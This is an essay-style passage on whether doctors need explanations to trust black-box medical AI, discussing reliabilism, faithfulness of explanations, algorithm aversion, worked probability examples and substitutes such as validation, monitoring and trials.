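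Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two further differences between aspirin and algorithms. Many algorithms change as they receive new data, while aspirin works the same way from year to year, and how an algorithm works depends on people rather than on nature. The first difference disappears if a manufacturer fixes the model's weights before selling it, although the patients can still change. The second matters more because nobody can redesign aspirin to make it easier to understand, but a developer can sometimes choose a more interpretable model. If the developer didn't, a hospital can reasonably ask why.

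Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor transfer is a fault in the model or its training data, and that explaining outputs doesn't fix it. A doctor can compare her patient's age and ethnicity with those of the training patients, just as she would with the patients in a drug trial. This works for recorded differences. But an ordinary description of the COVID-19 X-ray collections wouldn't have mentioned shoulder position or the style of the letters at the edge of the image, both of which affected the networks' outputs.

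Developers could try to avoid such problems without explaining anything, by training on far more varied data or removing every misleading cue. Grote doubts that either approach is enough in medicine, because privacy rules limit the sharing of records and there are too many possible cues to remove. Somebody therefore has to examine what the model relies on, but it need not be the doctor at the bedside. Researchers found the problem with the letters by studying the networks before using them to treat anyone, so Grote's objection gives hospitals a stronger reason to want models examined before use than to want every output explained.

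### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a general replacement for the explanation premise, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor may believe the dose because the program is reliable, even if she can't follow the calculation. Evidence that it is reliable can come from four sources:

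- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the problem itself or is an artefact of the model;
- the program's history of successes and failures in use;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't justify trust in a medical model. Suppose a black box diagnoses skin cancer, and a second program displays how the black box supposedly reached its diagnosis. A doctor who accepts the display needs a reason to think it describes the black box correctly. If the second program is also opaque, she seems to need a third to explain it, and so on.

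The regress argument is a fair warning about heat maps, but reliabilism itself provides a way to stop the regress. If a good record can justify belief in an unexplained diagnosis, it can also justify belief in the output of an explanation program. Researchers could plant known shortcuts in a hundred models and count how many the program reveals. If it revealed 95, a doctor would have decent grounds for believing it without a third program. Some explanations don't even need a second program, since a doctor can see how a short points score is calculated.

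Grote finds computational reliabilism too vague to be of much use yet. Formally, it requires only that the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced them than if an unreliable process produced them by luck. He objects that a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable. A model that is right 55% of the time beats one that is right 50% of the time, but no hospital should settle for 55%. The theory needs a minimum standard for each medical task, and Durán and Jongsma don't supply one.

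A doctor can believe a model's output without having good reason to act on it. For example, a model might detect an increased risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups accept the model's output and put safety first.

A little algebra shows how that can happen. Let p be the risk of infection, B the benefit of early treatment to a baby who would become infected, and H the harm of treatment to one who wouldn't. Treatment is worthwhile if

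pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

A doctor who thinks B is 20 times as large as H should treat at any risk above about 5%, while one who thinks it is five times as large should wait until the risk reaches about 17%. If the model's output is 10%, they will disagree about treatment even if both know exactly how the model produced that number. They need to discuss side effects and the parents' wishes, and explaining the model wouldn't replace that discussion.

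### A record that goes out of date

Véliz and colleagues grant that reliability can justify belief, but describe how a model can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine a model that grades cancers and has learned that patients from one area, near a toxic factory, tend to have serious ones. When a scan from that area is doubtful, the model grades the cancer as serious and is usually right. After the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model still grades doubtful cases from the area as serious, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have become dangerous.

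This would be hard to detect. Suppose 70 of every 100 doubtful scans from the area showed serious cancers while the factory was open, and only 20 do now. The model calls all of them serious, so its accuracy on these scans has fallen from 70% to 20%. But if these scans make up 1% of the hospital's total, the model's overall accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point.

A hospital that looked at this group separately might still miss the mistakes, because after a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, and not the four sources of evidence for reliability, can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

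Durán and Jongsma could answer that a model with an outdated record no longer counts as reliable. That's true, but the doctor still has to find out that the record is outdated. If she saw a faithful list of the findings behind the grade, with the patient's address near the top, and knew that the factory had closed, she could discount the grade for that patient immediately. A faithful explanation is therefore sometimes the quickest way to discover that a good record no longer applies, though this doesn't show that she needs one for every output.

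### Explanations that reassure without informing

The factory example depends on the explanation being faithful. In 2021, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists argued in two articles that doctors shouldn't expect faithfulness from the explanations they are likely to get. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called explaining individual outputs a "false hope" in health care. According to Grote, Boris Babic and colleagues advised health professionals to be wary of explanations generated after the fact and to focus on whether a model is safe and effective.

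Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation may be of little use even if it looks sensible. Suppose a program rates a breast scan "high risk" and highlights the parts that most influenced the rating, and those parts look relevant. If the doctor had already examined them and thought the risk was low, the highlighting gives her little reason to change her mind.

Even a faithful explanation may not be a reason to believe a model's output. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how a person or model reached a judgement, from justifications, which show that the judgement is a good one. For example, "The network relied on the letters at the edge of the X-ray" may faithfully explain a diagnosis of COVID-19, but it is a reason to reject the diagnosis. This weakens the case that trust requires an explanation. If knowing why a model produced an output isn't enough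 to justify believing it, the doctor needs further evidence, and that evidence might be enough by itself.

*Beyond Explainability*, an essay by Hackstadt, a student intern at an ethics centre, describes a mistake by IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Watson suggested a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, although the drug was for patients whose cancer had. It cited a study in which the drug had worked. A hurried doctor might have accepted the recommendation because the citation looked authoritative. But the citation also made the mistake easier to check, because a doctor could look up the study and see which patients it covered.

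Defenders of explanation can reply that the 2021 articles criticise current methods, not explanation as such. Babic and colleagues contrast these methods with models that people can read directly. According to Grote, they also think that a fair system for ranking patients by urgency has to use clinically meaningful variables. Nobody can confirm from accuracy alone that a black box uses such variables. The criticism of current methods leaves open how much a doctor should give up to get a better kind of explanation.

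### When a more accurate model does less good

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses diseases that a better one would have found. Hatherley and colleagues apply the same phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy. They argue that it may also harm patients, because a model can improve patients' health only if a clinician acts on its output.

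They are particularly concerned about algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. According to research they cite, it is most common among experts, among people who have seen the program make a mistake, and among people who find the program opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right in 75% of cases, a black box in 90% and a readable model in 86%. Doctors follow the black box half the time and the readable model 80% of the time, and otherwise use their own judgement. If they are no better than chance at choosing when to follow a model, the results are:

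0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5% with the black box

0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 75 = 83.8% with the readable model

The less accurate model helps patients more, but this result depends heavily on how often doctors follow the black box. If they followed it 60% of the time, they would be right in 84% of cases, and the black box would be the better choice. A hospital might reach that rate through training and experience, much as staff at Duke came to accept Sepsis Watch without explanations of its scores.

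Hatherley and colleagues also note that some clinicians don't need great accuracy. Some pathologists interviewed by Carrie Cai and colleagues wanted a tool that would only point out suspicious areas, which they would then interpret themselves. Such users may benefit more from understanding why the tool marked an area than from a few extra points of accuracy.

An accurate model doesn't always improve patients' health, but this doesn't support the premise that trust requires an explanation. A doctor may have excellent reason to believe an output and still ignore it. Whether explanations help accurate models improve health is a factual question, and in experiments so far, they have helped only modestly. London would also accept part of this objection, and Grote praises him for insisting that researchers judge medical models by what happens to patients and not just by their predictions. If a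 trial showed that patients lived longer when their doctors had access to a black-box model, that result would already include the cases in which doctors ignored it.

### When the doctor disagrees

A doctor who disagrees with a black-box model can't examine its reasoning, but she can use its error rates to decide how far to adjust her estimate, as in the earlier pneumonia calculation. How much the error rates help depends on whether the model is better than she is.

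Grote distinguishes models that are about as accurate as a clinician, such as one that serves as a second reader of mammograms, from models that are far more accurate, such as one that predicts kidney failure from thousands of entries in a patient's record. Take a yes-or-no question on which the doctor is right 80% of the time, and assume that she and the model make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the model is

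m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

where m is the model's accuracy and d is the doctor's. If the model is also right 80% of the time, the chance is 50%, so their records can't settle the matter. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance is about 83%, and the doctor should usually give way unless she knows something that the model doesn't.

An explanation is most useful when the doctor and the model are about equally good. Even then, she can often order another test, ask a second doctor or wait a day. She is left without these options only if the decision is urgent and no further test would help. A faithful explanation might then be all she has to go on, although she would have very little time to study it.

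### A surgeon, a diagnosis by exclusion and an unusual patient

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people on Twitter to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

In Hinton's example, the explanation premise implies that nobody should rely on the AI, so ten fewer of every 100 patients would be cured. Most of the citizens' jurors who considered strokes and kidney transplants would presumably object, and it is hard to argue that they would be wrong. The example also avoids the problem that Hatherley and colleagues raise, because a cure rate measures what happens to patients. If the cure rates are accurate and apply to the patient, the explanation premise is false.

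But those conditions are doing a lot of work. The following invented figures give exactly Hinton's cure rates:

| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 846 of 900 cured (94%) | 380 of 400 cured (95%) |
| Advanced cancers | 54 of 100 cured (54%) | 420 of 600 cured (70%) |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 cured (90%) | 800 of 1,000 cured (80%) |

The human surgeon does better with both stages of cancer but has a lower overall cure rate because she takes harder cases. A patient with advanced cancer who chose the AI would reduce their chance of a cure from 70% to 54%. An account of how the AI makes its incisions wouldn't reveal this. The patient needs the figures for each stage of cancer, or results from a trial that randomly assigned similar patients to each surgeon.

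Patients may also want things from a surgeon that a cure rate doesn't measure. Hatherley argues in *Data over dialogue* (2023) that medical AI is likely to weaken trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients. That is a reason to keep a doctor involved in the patient's care, and the doctor could still provide most of these things if the AI performed the operation.

Blackman and Veerapen's comparison of black boxes to diagnoses by exclusion is weaker than it looks. Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face, is a typical case. Its cause is uncertain, and doctors diagnose it by ruling out other conditions, such as a stroke, a tumour or Lyme disease.

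Diagnosis by exclusion shows that doctors can do without an explanation of the disease, but it is a poor example of doing without an explanation of the diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses Bell's palsy can't say what caused it, but she can list the conditions she considered and the findings that ruled each one out. A black box provides no such list. Suppose four conditions could explain a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. If tests rule out the second and third, the probability of the first rises to 50/60, or 83%, and that of the fourth to 17%. A doctor who forgot the fourth condition would be certain of the first, but a colleague who read her list could spot the omission.

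The hardest case for reliabilists is a patient unlike those in the training data. Suppose a chest X-ray model is right for 90% of patients, but 1% of patients have had a lung removed, and the training images included no one like them. The model could be right for only half of these patients and 90.4% of the others, and its overall accuracy would still be 90%. A test on 1,000 patients would include about ten from this group. If the model were right for five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in the group would run from roughly 19% to 81%, so a doctor would learn almost nothing about how reliable it is for such patients.

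The model's record gives the doctor good reason to believe its output for a patient she knows nothing about, but much less for a patient she knows has one lung. This suggests replacing the original premise with a weaker one, that a doctor has good reason to believe an output only if she has reason to think the model's record applies to the patient in front of her. An explanation is one way to get such a reason. If a heat map is brightest over the side with no lung, she should ignore the output. But a heat map that is brightest over the remaining lung wouldn't show that the model had correctly accounted for the missing one, so she would be wiser to look for results from testing the model on similar patients or do without it.

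### What could stand in for an explanation

Hospitals can gather other evidence that a model's record applies to their patients. Each kind can miss certain errors:

| Substitute | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Accuracy on patients from other sources | Shortcuts that work at every site tested |
| Local testing | Accuracy at the hospital that will use the model | Mistakes about rare patients, and later changes |
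| Monitoring | Accuracy during use | Mistakes that affect few patients or that treatment hides |
| Stated uncertainty | How sure the model is about one patient | Confident mistakes about unfamiliar patients |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Harm to small groups, and changes after the trial |

Durán and Jongsma use Watson for Oncology to illustrate the need for local testing, since the system was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital can also look for errors among particular groups of patients. Grote recommends an auditing method by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues that does this for underserved groups, but he notes that it tests only the model. A model could pass the audit and still cause harm because doctors misread its outputs.

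Stated uncertainty is the only one of these substitutes that concerns the individual patient, so it comes closest to replacing an explanation. It is also easy to get wrong. CheXNet outputs a probability of pneumonia for any image of 224 by 224 pixels, even one that is not a chest X-ray, and nothing in its final formula moves that probability toward 0.5 when the image is unlike the training data. A hospital that wants a warning about unusual patients needs to add and test a separate check of whether the input resembles the training data.

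Developers can also examine what a model relies on without explaining each output. Grote describes how the developers of a model that predicts acute kidney injury removed the influence of individual variables to see how its predictions changed. They also checked whether it could predict known biological markers of the condition. Grote considers these checks useful but not a guarantee, because the model has so many inputs. Hackstadt would use explanation methods only for this kind of audit, never to explain individual predictions to patients. That restriction goes too far if the explanation is known to be faithful, as the factory example shows, but it is sensible for methods that have failed their tests.

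Most of the substitutes in the table could miss an error that Hackstadt describes. A 2021 investigation of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a company that makes medical records software, found that it performed worse than the company had claimed and raised many false alarms. According to Hackstadt, the model also relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis, so these signs could predict it for years at every hospital that tested the model. The alerts would be correct but give doctors no new information. A randomised trial could show that such alerts didn't help patients, but someone would have to look at the model's inputs to find out why.
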